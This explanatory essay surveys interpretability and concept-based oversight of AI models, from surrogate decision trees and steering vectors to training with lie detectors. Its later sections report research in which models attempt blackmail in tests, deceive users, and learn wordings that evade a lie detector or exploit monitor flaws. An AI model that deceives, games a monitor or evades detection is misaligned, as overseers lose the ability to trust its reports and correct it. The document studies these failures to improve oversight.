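Suppose a network steers a warehouse robot. A tree fitted to its decisions might first check whether a person is in the robot's path, and predict a stop if so. Otherwise, it might predict a stop only if the floor is wet and the load is heavy. The tree can use only the concepts in its vocabulary. If the robot really stops for reflective jackets and "reflective jacket" isn't in the vocabulary, the tree will use "person in path" as the nearest substitute.

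### An equation and a program

An equation suits behaviour that varies by degrees, such as the probabilities a language model gives to possible answers. One example is Gur-Arieh and colleagues' formula for how models look up items in a list. The formula matched the models' behaviour poorly when it used only an item's place in the list, which shows that an equation can fail if it leaves out part of a mechanism.

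*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) turns trained transformers into programs in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. A RASP program to find the most common letter so far could give equal weight to every position up to the current one, average their letters and output the letter with the largest share. For "aabac", the shares of "a", "b" and "c" are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, so the output is "a". An attention head that attends equally to those positions could do the averaging.

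Earlier work had shown that transformers can carry out such programs, but not that trained transformers do so in a form people can read. The paper defines a dialect of RASP with variables that refer to tokens and positions, and translates the network into it. The translation exactly reproduces the input-output behaviour of a GPT-2-style transformer, assuming that layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations, is linear. The resulting program is often short. This is also useful for predicting whether a transformer trained on short inputs will handle longer ones, because some researchers conjecture that it will if the task has a short program.

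### How 99 percent agreement can miss every dangerous case

Suppose the warehouse robot makes 10,000 decisions, and in 20 of them it drives towards a person who has no reflective jacket. The tree matches the network in 9,900 cases, or 99 percent. If the 20 dangerous decisions are among the 100 mismatches, the tree predicts a stop in all 20, and a supervisor who relies on it will believe that the robot always stops for people. A tree that matched only 9,700 decisions but got all 20 right would be far more useful, despite its lower score.

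A surrogate could easily miss exactly these cases. A readable tree has room for only a few branches, and a branch that corrects 20 decisions in 10,000 barely improves its score. A smaller test may not reveal the problem either. If the supervisor checks 500 of the 10,000 decisions at random, the sample will contain none of the 20 more than a third of the time.

The supervisor can do better by collecting cases with a person in the path and reporting agreement on those separately. But that requires knowing in advance which situations are dangerous and having a vocabulary that distinguishes them from safe ones, which here means adding "reflective jacket".

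### Matching outputs or matching steps

Even perfect agreement on outputs doesn't show that a surrogate works the way the network does. A program that adds by carrying agrees with Claude 3.5 Haiku on every sum the model gets right, although the model doesn't carry. To test whether the steps match, researchers have to intervene inside the network, as they do in tests of causal abstraction.

Matching the steps is worth the effort when a supervisor needs to predict behaviour in conditions nobody has sampled, or wants to know why a model did something. Imitating outputs works even on systems whose internals are secret, and it can produce a short answer where a full account of the steps would involve thousands of neurons. An accurate rule about stopping is enough for an inspector who only wants to know when the robot stops, but the inspector shouldn't treat it as a description of the robot's reasoning.

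### "Why this plan and not mine?"

People often want to know why a system chose one course of action over another they had in mind. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to answer these questions by learning only the part of a planning model needed for the answer. The agent must have some internal model or simulator of its task, but people don't have to be able to read it.

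Their main example is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent plans to jump over a skull and fetch a key, at a total cost of 20. A user suggests walking left past the skull or attacking it, an action the researchers added. The simulator shows that walking left fails and that attacking costs more. The method then has to explain why in the user's own concepts, such as "skull on the left" or "on a ladder". A classifier for each concept, trained on positive and negative examples, detects it in the game's state.

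To explain the failure, the method looks for a missing **precondition**, something that must be true for an action to work:

1. List every concept that is absent in the state where the action failed. Here these might be "no skull on the left", "on a ladder" and "holding the key".
2. Sample nearby states by taking random steps from states in either plan.
3. Whenever the action works in a sampled state, cross out any listed concept that is absent there. If the agent can walk left without being on a ladder or holding the key, both of those go.
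4. Report a concept that survives. The user learns that walking left failed because there was a skull on the left.

When a user's plan would work but costs more than the agent's, the method looks for concepts that guarantee a minimum cost for the plan's actions. Sreedharan and colleagues tested this on versions of Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes. In one version, a push costs 10 instead of 1 unless the player has turned on a switch. A plan that needs three pushes with the switch off therefore costs at least 30, which explains why the agent prefers a plan costing 20. The search begins with one concept per action and adds more only if the guaranteed costs don't exceed the cost of the agent's plan.

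A concept can survive by coincidence, so the method attaches a probability to each explanation. A true precondition is present in every state where the action works, while an irrelevant concept is present only as often as it is in general. Let *p* be that general frequency and *q* the probability, before looking, that the concept is irrelevant. After one state in which the action works and the concept is present:

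probability that it is irrelevant = *pq* / (*pq* + 1 − *q*)

If *q* is 0.5 and the concept occurs in 20 percent of states, this is 0.1/0.6, so the probability that the concept is a precondition rises to 0.83. If it occurs in 90 percent of states, the probability rises only to 0.53. The full version allows for classifier errors, so a single apparent absence lowers this probability but does not reduce it to zero.

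The method found the right precondition or cost in every case tested. Its confidence averaged above 0.99 for the costs but was only about 0.5 for the three preconditions on the first screen of *Montezuma's Revenge*, because those concepts were present in most states. A supervisor who required 90 percent confidence would have received none of those three correct explanations.

Sreedharan and colleagues also ran two user studies with students. In one, 19 of 20 participants preferred being told the missing precondition to being told only which action had failed. For explanations of costs, the paper's table lists 16 of 20 as preferring the version with concepts, but its appendix lists 14, which would not be clearly better than chance. In the other study, participants played Sokoban and got an explanation whenever a push failed. The 23 who read explanations in concepts finished in 44 seconds on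 average, compared with 134 seconds for the 25 who saw a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that matter to an agent.

The difference is large, but it measures how well people understood the game. They learned from the explanation that the switch had to be on, and anyone who knows that can solve the puzzle without knowing anything about the agent. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that if an agent doesn't act according to its own model of the task, such explanations could lead people to trust it when they shouldn't. The learned rules have an interface role, and they can be true of the task even when the agent reached its decision in some other way.

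### When no rule fits

If nobody had supplied a concept for the skull, the sampling would eventually eliminate every concept on the list. The method treats an empty list as a sign that the vocabulary is incomplete. For costs, the sign is that even the largest sets of concepts can't account for the difference between the plans.

The system then has to obtain the missing concept. Asking the user for more concepts may produce many irrelevant ones, so Sreedharan and colleagues propose, but do not test, highlighting the part of the screen that seems to matter and asking what is there. A user who sees the skull highlighted could supply "skull on the left" with some examples. The highlighting would only have to prompt the user, because the system would then train a classifier on the examples and put the new concept through the same sampling test.

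The signal can be wrong in both directions. With less accurate classifiers, the simple version of the method sometimes eliminated the true precondition and reported a gap in the list that did not exist, which was one reason for adding probabilities. The method can also miss a real gap, which is harder to notice. If the list lacks the skull but contains another concept that happened to be present in every sampled state where walking left worked, the method will give that concept as the explanation. Kambhampati and colleagues warn of a similar mistake when a machine interprets people's demonstrations, and recommend that the machine always keep some uncertainty about any hypothesis.

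All this assumes that the user has a word for what is missing. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that human vocabulary may be too small for superhuman systems, and that the machine might then have to teach people new concepts, as tutoring software does.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

Chess is a good place to try this because machines have long played it better than people and experts can check the results. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, yet McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found they could accurately predict many human chess concepts from its activations. Many of these concepts became predictable at about the point in training when AlphaZero's knowledge of openings developed rapidly.

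A machine trained without human examples can therefore develop some concepts that overlap with human ones, at least when both it and humans have to solve the same problem. This is more encouraging than Kambhampati and colleagues' comparison with Wittgenstein's lion, although being able to predict a concept doesn't show that the network uses it.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lack. They began with positions where a version of AlphaZero disagreed with a clearly weaker version about the best move. AlphaZero chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations, so the researchers could compare the line it preferred with lines it had rejected. They looked for a vector with few non-zero numbers on which, at every step,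 the network's activations scored higher along the preferred line than along the rejected ones. Such a vector may represent the reason for a whole plan.

The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), tested the general approach on strategic themes that people already have names for. Adding a theme's vector to the activations could make the network choose the right move more often in puzzles on that theme, and the most accurate vectors helped most.

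The new vectors had to pass two filters:

- **Teachability.** An early version of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the final one on the relevant positions trained on examples of the concept. The researchers then tested it on unseen examples and compared it with a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
- **Novelty.** The researchers compared activations from AlphaZero's games with activations from games between grandmasters. They kept a vector only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could always reconstruct it more accurately. This removed 27.1 percent of the rest.

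Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both. The other 983 would not all be beyond human understanding, since many candidates were familiar concepts or applied to only one position.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Four of the world's best players, all current or former world champions of some kind, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct only if it was AlphaZero's move.

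| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In total, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 51 after. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a sensible square. AlphaZero moved it further, let Black chase it away with a pawn, then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. Although the bishop ended up in the same place, the pawn's advance had weakened the shelter of Black's king. White could later sacrifice the queen and still have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would have lost without the pawn's advance. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on this concept before studying AlphaZero's lines and two of four afterwards.

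The researchers describe the concept as using threats against an opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, but warn that this description may not capture its full depth. A player could therefore learn to apply the concept even if no one can describe it adequately.

Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept because it had only four players and the puzzles varied in difficulty. The players may also have simply learned to look for strange-looking moves. The researchers think this is unlikely for people who search for such moves professionally, but they could have tested it by showing some grandmasters AlphaZero's lines for unrelated puzzles, just as they had trained one copy of the student network on unrelated positions. The study is decent evidence that top players can learn from AlphaZero's plans, but weaker evidence that they learned the concepts that the vectors represent.

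### Coining words for machines

A concept taught only by examples is hard to discuss or put into a rule. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing words for such concepts. They argue that a new word can combine with the rest of the language and guards against false familiarity. The name "sentiment neuron" suggests that the machine's concept is the human one, whereas a label such as "sentiment-M" is a reminder that the two may differ.

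One method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary as a single token and trains only that token's vector. Each training example is an ordinary request that uses the word, paired with one response that has the desired property and one that lacks it. All other weights stay fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before unless someone uses the word.

They tried this on Google's Gemma model. When they repeatedly asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always said 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had only about a 20 percent chance of including a randomly chosen number. Random guessing would reach 69 percent after 10 guesses. A new word meaning roughly "different" made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

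Another word was meant to help people understand one of the model's concepts. Gemma rated its own answers, and the researchers trained the word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-rated ones. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" this kind of good, the model refused on safety grounds, and refusals were often the answers it rated lowest. The effect was modest, with answers averaging 3.8 out of 5 when requested as extremely good in this sense and 3.2 when requested as extremely not good.

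Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, measured how well such words work and asked the model what they meant. They then tested the model's descriptions by using them in place of the words. They scored each word and description by how much of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples it closed. Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the "single sentence" examples averaged 1.2, so a score of 98 percent means about 2 sentences.

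| Concept | New word | Description from the model's answers | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

Some of the synonyms would puzzle a human reader. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut the median for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 to 4. The researchers call such words "machine-only synonyms". They show the limit of the substitution test, because a description can control the model even if a person can't tell from it what the concept is. Natural language autoencoders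 can develop similar private codes.

The word closest to a true machine concept was trained on answers that were more probable than a reference answer under a stronger Gemini model, a property people have no word for. The new word produced such answers 67 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for putting five examples in the prompt. It also combined with words for "short" and "containing numbers", though requesting all three properties at once worked less well. People can now request such answers, but they still don't know what the answers have in common.

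A coined word may be useful even when users can't access it. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tied unwanted traits to a new token during training and then removed the token. This largely kept users from triggering reckless advice about sports and finance, but it failed for sycophancy and harassment.

### Whether people can keep up

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect superhuman systems to widen the gap between human and machine concepts because "by definition, we do not yet know how to do what we can't." This is true, but people can understand some things they cannot do. The grandmaster who missed the bishop move could see why it was strong after studying AlphaZero's line, and mathematicians regularly follow proofs they could not have found. People might also describe a new concept in existing words, at greater length. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be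 possible for any concept but think long descriptions are too clumsy to combine and reuse.

The chess study is evidence that people can learn some of the new terms, though under very favourable conditions. The pupils were among the best players alive, the researchers had selected concepts that another network could learn, and the pupils' answers could be checked against AlphaZero's moves. Part of AlphaZero's strength also comes from calculating more than a person can, and learning new terms will not give people that ability. As Marconato and colleagues would expect, the result depends on who is learning the concept. One that a world champion can learn from four examples may be useless to a regulator.

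A growing technical vocabulary seems more likely than either complete understanding or complete failure. Specialists would learn the terms that matter for their work, as doctors do, and others would have to rely on the specialists. This could take a lot of work if every new model needed its own dictionary. The word "lack" shortened answers from both Gemma and Gemini, which is slight evidence that some terms may carry over between models, but both models come from Google.

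## Correcting and instructing a model through concepts

A supervisor who finds a concept inside a model usually wants to act on it, and may want a medical assistant to give more weight to chest pain or a coding agent to stop inventing results. Their instructions can take effect while the model is running, during its training, or through written rules.

### Steering while the model runs

Steering adds a concept vector to the model's activations as it works:

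*h*ₙ ← *h*ₙ + ε*v*ₙ

Here *h*ₙ and *v*ₙ are the activation and the concept vector at layer *n*, and ε is the strength. A positive ε promotes the concept and a negative one suppresses it.

In the red-wing example, photographs without a red wing had an average activation of (1, 1, 2), and the concept vector was (2, 1, 2). Adding the vector at a strength of 1 gives (3, 2, 4), the average for photographs with a red wing. A strength of 5 gives (11, 6, 12), which is far from any activation the model produced without steering. If the rest of the network does not use this direction, steering has no effect at any strength.

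The choice of layers also matters. Davarmanesh and colleagues steered 25 concepts in two Llama models. Steering nearly all the layers worked best in the smaller model. In the larger one, steering about 70 layers worked best, though steering roughly half of the model's layers worked about as well. In the larger models they examined, the most useful layers were near the front for Llama and near the back for Qwen, so settings that work for one model may not suit another.

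Their benchmark measured whether responses expressed the concept, so its high success rates don't show how steering affects the model's other behaviour. Steering a model to stop it from remarking on tests, for example, can also make it more dangerous. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words from Claude Sonnet 4.5 during the blackmail test. The model then said it was being tested in 3 percent of runs instead of 71 percent, but it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none.

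### A trial on missed medical hazards

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, March 2026) tests a version of this question, which is whether researchers can correct a model's mistakes by changing concepts inside it.

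The task was to decide whether a patient's message described a hazard that required action. A physician wrote 200 of the 400 cases, and the rest were real messages from patients in Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme. Three physicians judged 144 cases hazardous and 256 harmless. Steerling-8B, the language model with a layer of named concepts, detected 51 of the hazards (35 percent). Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model, detected 65 (45 percent).

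Information about the hazards was nevertheless easy to find inside Qwen. Given one hazardous and one harmless case at random, a linear probe gave the hazardous one the higher score 98 percent of the time. Basu and colleagues then tried to turn this information into better answers:

- In Steerling-8B, they set the 20 concepts most associated with each kind of hazard to chosen values.
- In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder and fixed its 20 most relevant features at the levels typical of detected hazards.
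- They used the logit lens to choose a layer in Qwen, then added the difference between the average activations for detected and missed hazards. They call this activation patching.
- At the next layer, which their probes had picked out, they added a vector calculated in the same way, which they call a truthfulness separator vector.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
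|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts set high within their normal range | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen, activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
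| Qwen, separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, random vector, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The Steerling-8B rows cover only the cases the physician wrote. Switching off the model's hazard concepts changed its answers in both directions, much as switching off random concepts did, when it should have made the model miss more hazards. One likely reason is that the model was already poor at telling hazards from harmless cases. It flagged 35 percent of the hazards and 30 percent of the harmless cases, so many of its correct detections were probably luck, and any disturbance would change which hazards it caught.

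Basu and colleagues instead blame the concept layer, where 99.92 percent of the values were below 0.01. That figure is weak evidence because Steerling-8B is designed to activate at most 32 of its 33,732 named concepts for each token, so nearly all values would be close to zero even if the model relied heavily on the active ones.

The autoencoder result is also hard to interpret. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But they trained the autoencoder on only about 63,000 activations, and it was not very sparse, typically using 1,455 features per token. The effect was also exactly zero, even for random features, which could mean the set-up was faulty.

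The separator vector did best, with a net gain of 15 cases at strength 10. No random vector was tested at that strength, but at strength 5 a random vector lost more detections than it gained, so the direction probably matters. However, the counts leave out the harmless cases. A vector that made Qwen raise the alarm at every message would be useless in a clinic, but it would correct all 79 misses and lose no detections.

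The paper overstates the gap between what Qwen "knows" and what it does, which it puts at 53 percentage points. The figure is a probe's ranking score minus the share of hazards Qwen detected, and these are different kinds of measures. The program that read Qwen's answers also missed advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better program, Qwen's detection rate rose from 45 to 73 percent.

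The probe's score may not show that the model knows much either. The probe already scored 0.96 at the earliest layer, before the model had done much processing, so the words in the messages may have been nearly enough to identify the hazards. The physician had also written 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages. By the present author's calculation, a probe that recognised only where a case came from would score about 0.83.

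The study is still good evidence that finding a concept doesn't give a supervisor a reliable way to correct the behaviour. It is weaker evidence for the "fundamental limitations" the paper suggests, since it tested two small models on one task. Basu and colleagues also propose a simpler use for the probe, as a separate alarm that sends doubtful cases to a person. A wrong answer from the model could then go uncorrected without anyone relying on it.

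### Advice about objects

Unlike steering, training can change how a model processes its inputs. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) presents EXPAND, a system that lets people advise a game-playing agent by pointing out relevant objects. The same group made the argument for symbols as a common language.

The agent learns by reinforcement, which means trying actions and receiving rewards. A trainer watches recordings of its play, marks actions as good or bad, and indicates which objects matter, such as the car ahead. An object detector finds these objects in the image, and a program blurs everything else. Training then penalises any difference between the agent's judgments of the original and blurred images:

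loss = average of |*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*f*(*s*), *a*)|

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the agent's estimate of the future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*, and *f*(*s*) is a blurred copy of *s*. Suppose the estimate for braking at a stop sign is 5 with the original image and 3 when only the trees are blurred. The trees must have affected the estimate, so the difference of 2 becomes a penalty that pushes the agent to ignore them.

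In Pong and a simple taxi task, EXPAND learned to play nearly perfectly with about 35 percent less experience and feedback than methods using only good-or-bad judgments. In the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, it did no better than the same agent without the object advice. Most of these experiments used a program in place of a human trainer. In a small test on a driving game, people had up to 30 minutes to give feedback. They gave 2,026 judgments when they also named objects and 2,405 when they didn't, so naming objects took little extra effort. The agents learned better from the judgments with objects, even though there were fewer of them.

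Blurring images without knowing which objects mattered did not help, so the advice supplied real information, although the agent still worked with pixels. But a trainer can't use a list of objects to express how they are related. For example, a trainer could tell the agent that the stop sign matters, but not that it should ignore signs facing the other way.

### Choosing what a dataset teaches

Developers of language models often train them on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. A model may learn the wrong lesson from these pairs. If the preferred responses are more helpful but also more flattering, it may learn to flatter.

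In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) use sparse autoencoder features before training begins to find concepts that distinguish preferred from rejected responses. A person then decides which of these concepts the model should not learn. With this method, the researchers found that training on the public dataset Dolci made a model easier to trick into giving harmful answers.

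They explain the problem with a standard result about training with a reward *r*:

probability after training ∝ probability before × *e*^(*r*/β)

A larger β keeps the model closer to its earlier behaviour. Suppose a plain answer and a flattering one are equally likely at first, with rewards of 2.0 and 2.6. If β is 0.2, the flattering answer becomes *e*³, or about 20, times as likely as the plain one. A developer can subtract a score for flattery from the reward. If this lowers the flattering answer's reward to 1.6, the plain answer becomes *e*², or about 7.4, times as likely as the flattering one.

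Developers can also filter out examples that teach flattery, or add an instruction to flatter during training and remove it afterwards. A less intuitive method is to add a vector that steers the model towards flattery while it trains. Because the vector already accounts for the flattery in the examples, training is less likely to build it into the weights. Developers then remove the vector after training.

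Bhalla and colleagues tested these methods by rewriting 5 percent of the training data to teach traits such as overconfidence and formality. All four methods substantially reduced the unwanted traits, but removing individual tokens was less reliable for traits spread through a whole response.

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers can derive a "persona vector" from a plain-language description of a trait, then use it to screen data or steer the model during training. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) uses steering to predict the effects of training on a dataset. It summarises the dataset as an activation vector, adds the vector to a copy of the model that hasn't been trained on that data, and checks for unwanted behaviour. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes work that trained a model on those of its own answers that agreed with its internal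 signals of truthfulness, which reduced invented claims.

### Training the answer to a question nobody asks

In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers described a less direct method, **counterfactual reflection training**. Since silent reasoning often uses representations of words the model might say later, changing what it would say when asked to reflect might change how it behaves when nobody asks. They tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5:

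1. They started the model on about 10,000 tasks and stopped each run at a random point.
2. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. The model wrote an answer with the help of 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document about how the model should behave.
4. The researchers removed the principles and trained the model to produce the answer without them. Only the text of the reflection counted towards the training loss.

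The researchers then measured behaviour without asking the model to reflect. In one test, the model had to summarise a search for software bugs in which an agent had found nothing and planted a bug itself. In the other, it played a professional with hidden instructions to deceive the user, for example by exaggerating legal risks to earn higher fees. Another model graded dishonesty from 0 to 1.

After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" became more prominent in the J-space while the model read these prompts. To find out whether they mattered, the researchers removed the directions for 176 such words in the first test and 63 in the second:

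| Test | Original model | Trained model | Original, words removed | Trained, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In the bug test, removing the words eliminated most of the improvement but did not affect the original model. This is strong evidence that the implanted concepts helped cause the honest behaviour. In the other test, removing them also made the original model more deceptive. The difference between the models shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of the improvement there must have depended on something else.

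The results are promising, but they come from one small model and two tests of honesty. Some training examples also resembled the bug test, since they showed the model cheating on coding tasks. A useful follow-up would test whether reflections about honesty also make a model more careful in other areas, such as handling private data.

### One rule in two languages

The constitution is written in ordinary language, but developers can also express rules in a formal notation that a program can check. Kambhampati and colleagues mention reward machines as one way to give an agent such advice. A **reward machine** tracks what has happened so far and gives rewards that depend on it. A **runtime monitor** can track the same events, but it raises an alarm or blocks an action while the system is running.

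Suppose an AI agent manages a person's files. A formal rule might be:

- If the agent deletes file *f* at time *t*, the user must have confirmed the deletion of *f* at an earlier time *s*, and nobody may have edited *f* between *s* and *t*.

A reward machine for this rule needs two states for each file, "confirmed" and "unconfirmed". A confirmation switches the file to "confirmed", and an edit switches it back. The agent loses 10 points if it deletes an unconfirmed file. The penalty discourages such deletions during training but can't guarantee that the agent will obey the rule later. A runtime monitor with the same states could block the deletion.

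An ordinary-language version might be:

- Do not destroy someone's work without their informed agreement.

| What the agent does | Formal rule | Ordinary-language rule |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a report without asking | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Replaces the report's text with a blank page | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Deletes 4,000 files after the user clicks "yes" on a long list | Allowed | Probably forbidden |
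| Deletes a temporary file it made itself | Forbidden | Allowed |

The formal rule always gives the same answer, and a program can check it thousands of times a second. But it covers only the events its author thought of, and it relies on the monitor to recognise a "deletion" or "confirmation" correctly. The author could add clauses about blank pages and temporary files, but each one makes the rule harder to read. As with a statement in Lean, the program can check the rule but not whether it expresses what the author meant.

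The ordinary-language rule covers cases nobody foresaw, but a person or another model has to judge what counts as "informed", and judges can disagree or make mistakes. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants from Claude, and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. This division seems sensible. Exact rules suit actions that are easy to recognise and terrible to get wrong, but far more cases depend on context, where explanations work better.

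Neither a monitor's rules nor a constitution's principles have to match the model's internal computation. A monitor can block a deletion regardless of the computation that led the agent to attempt it. A principle in a constitution, however, influences the model only if training gives the words some effect on its behaviour. Sun points out that such documents express human expectations in a form that people can debate, revise and enforce.

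### When a model learns to avoid the detector

Developers may want to use a detector for lies or cheating as part of that training. If the model loses reward whenever the detector raises an alarm, it can avoid the penalty by stopping the bad behaviour, or by continuing it and changing the signal the detector responds to. Both avoid the penalty equally well, so the penalty alone doesn't favour honesty.

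Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied when training with a lie detector makes a model honest and when it teaches the model to evade the detector. They made a dataset of 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one conversation, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. The lie detector, a probe on a Llama model's activations, helped label the training data. An undetected lie scored 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1.

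If the detector catches a lie with probability *p*, the lie is worth on average:

2(1 − *p*) − *p* = 2 − 3*p*

A model trained with a detector that catches 57 percent of lies still lied in 93 percent of its answers. Lying earns more points than telling the truth only if *p*, the chance that the detector catches a lie, is below one third. At 57 percent, the average lie earns only 0.29 points, which should have made the truth the better choice. But *p* varies from lie to lie, and the model found wordings that the detector rarely caught.

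| Training method | Lies in the data that the detector caught | Answers that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| Model tries out its own answers | 95% | 8% |
| Model tries out its own answers | 57% | 93% |
| Model learns from fixed pairs of answers | 82% | 15% |

Three conditions made honesty more likely. The first was a detector that caught most lies. When models learned by trying out their own answers, honesty changed sharply at a detection rate of around 75 percent. The second was learning from fixed pairs, which was safer because the model got no feedback on new wordings. The third was a strong penalty for departing from the original model, set by β in the earlier formula. With a detector that caught about 70 percent of lies, a high β brought lying close to zero, while a low β led to undetected lies about 90 percent of the time. At very low values of β, all the lies followed one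 template that began with "[Responding with caution]".

These models evaded the detector only by changing their text. Cundy and Gleave always ran the detector on the original model's activations, so changes inside the trained model could not affect the detector's result. If a detector reads the activations of the model being trained, the model could evade it in both ways. They used one dataset and models with at most 8 billion parameters, and they don't know whether the same thresholds apply to larger models. Detectors tend to work better on larger models, but those models may also learn from fewer successful lies.

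Other evidence is mixed. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* reports that using probes as a reward reduced a model's invented claims, and that the probes still worked as monitors afterwards. *Steering RL Training* compared penalising answers flagged by a monitor with excluding them from training. Penalties prevented more cheating on coding tasks, but they also harmed the model's coding more when the monitors were inaccurate. Some models learned to exploit flaws in the monitors.

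Researchers also disagree about whether it is safer to give the model only the probe's score, without letting training calculate directly how to change the activations the probe reads. A commenter on *it is reasonable to research how to use model internals* suspects that using only scores could be worse, because direct optimisation would probably defeat only that probe, while a model that learns from scores might find ways to avoid other probes too.

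The danger therefore depends on how a concept is used in training. If a flattery score is subtracted from the reward, a model that tries out its own answers can earn more reward by flattering in ways the score misses. Filtering the data before training gives the model no such feedback, though the filter may still miss some examples. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a second monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the first. If the two disagree much more often after training than before, the model has probably learned to change the first monitor's signal. If they still agree, both may be missing the same problem, so the developer also needs to test the behaviour itself, as Anthropic did with the planted bugs.
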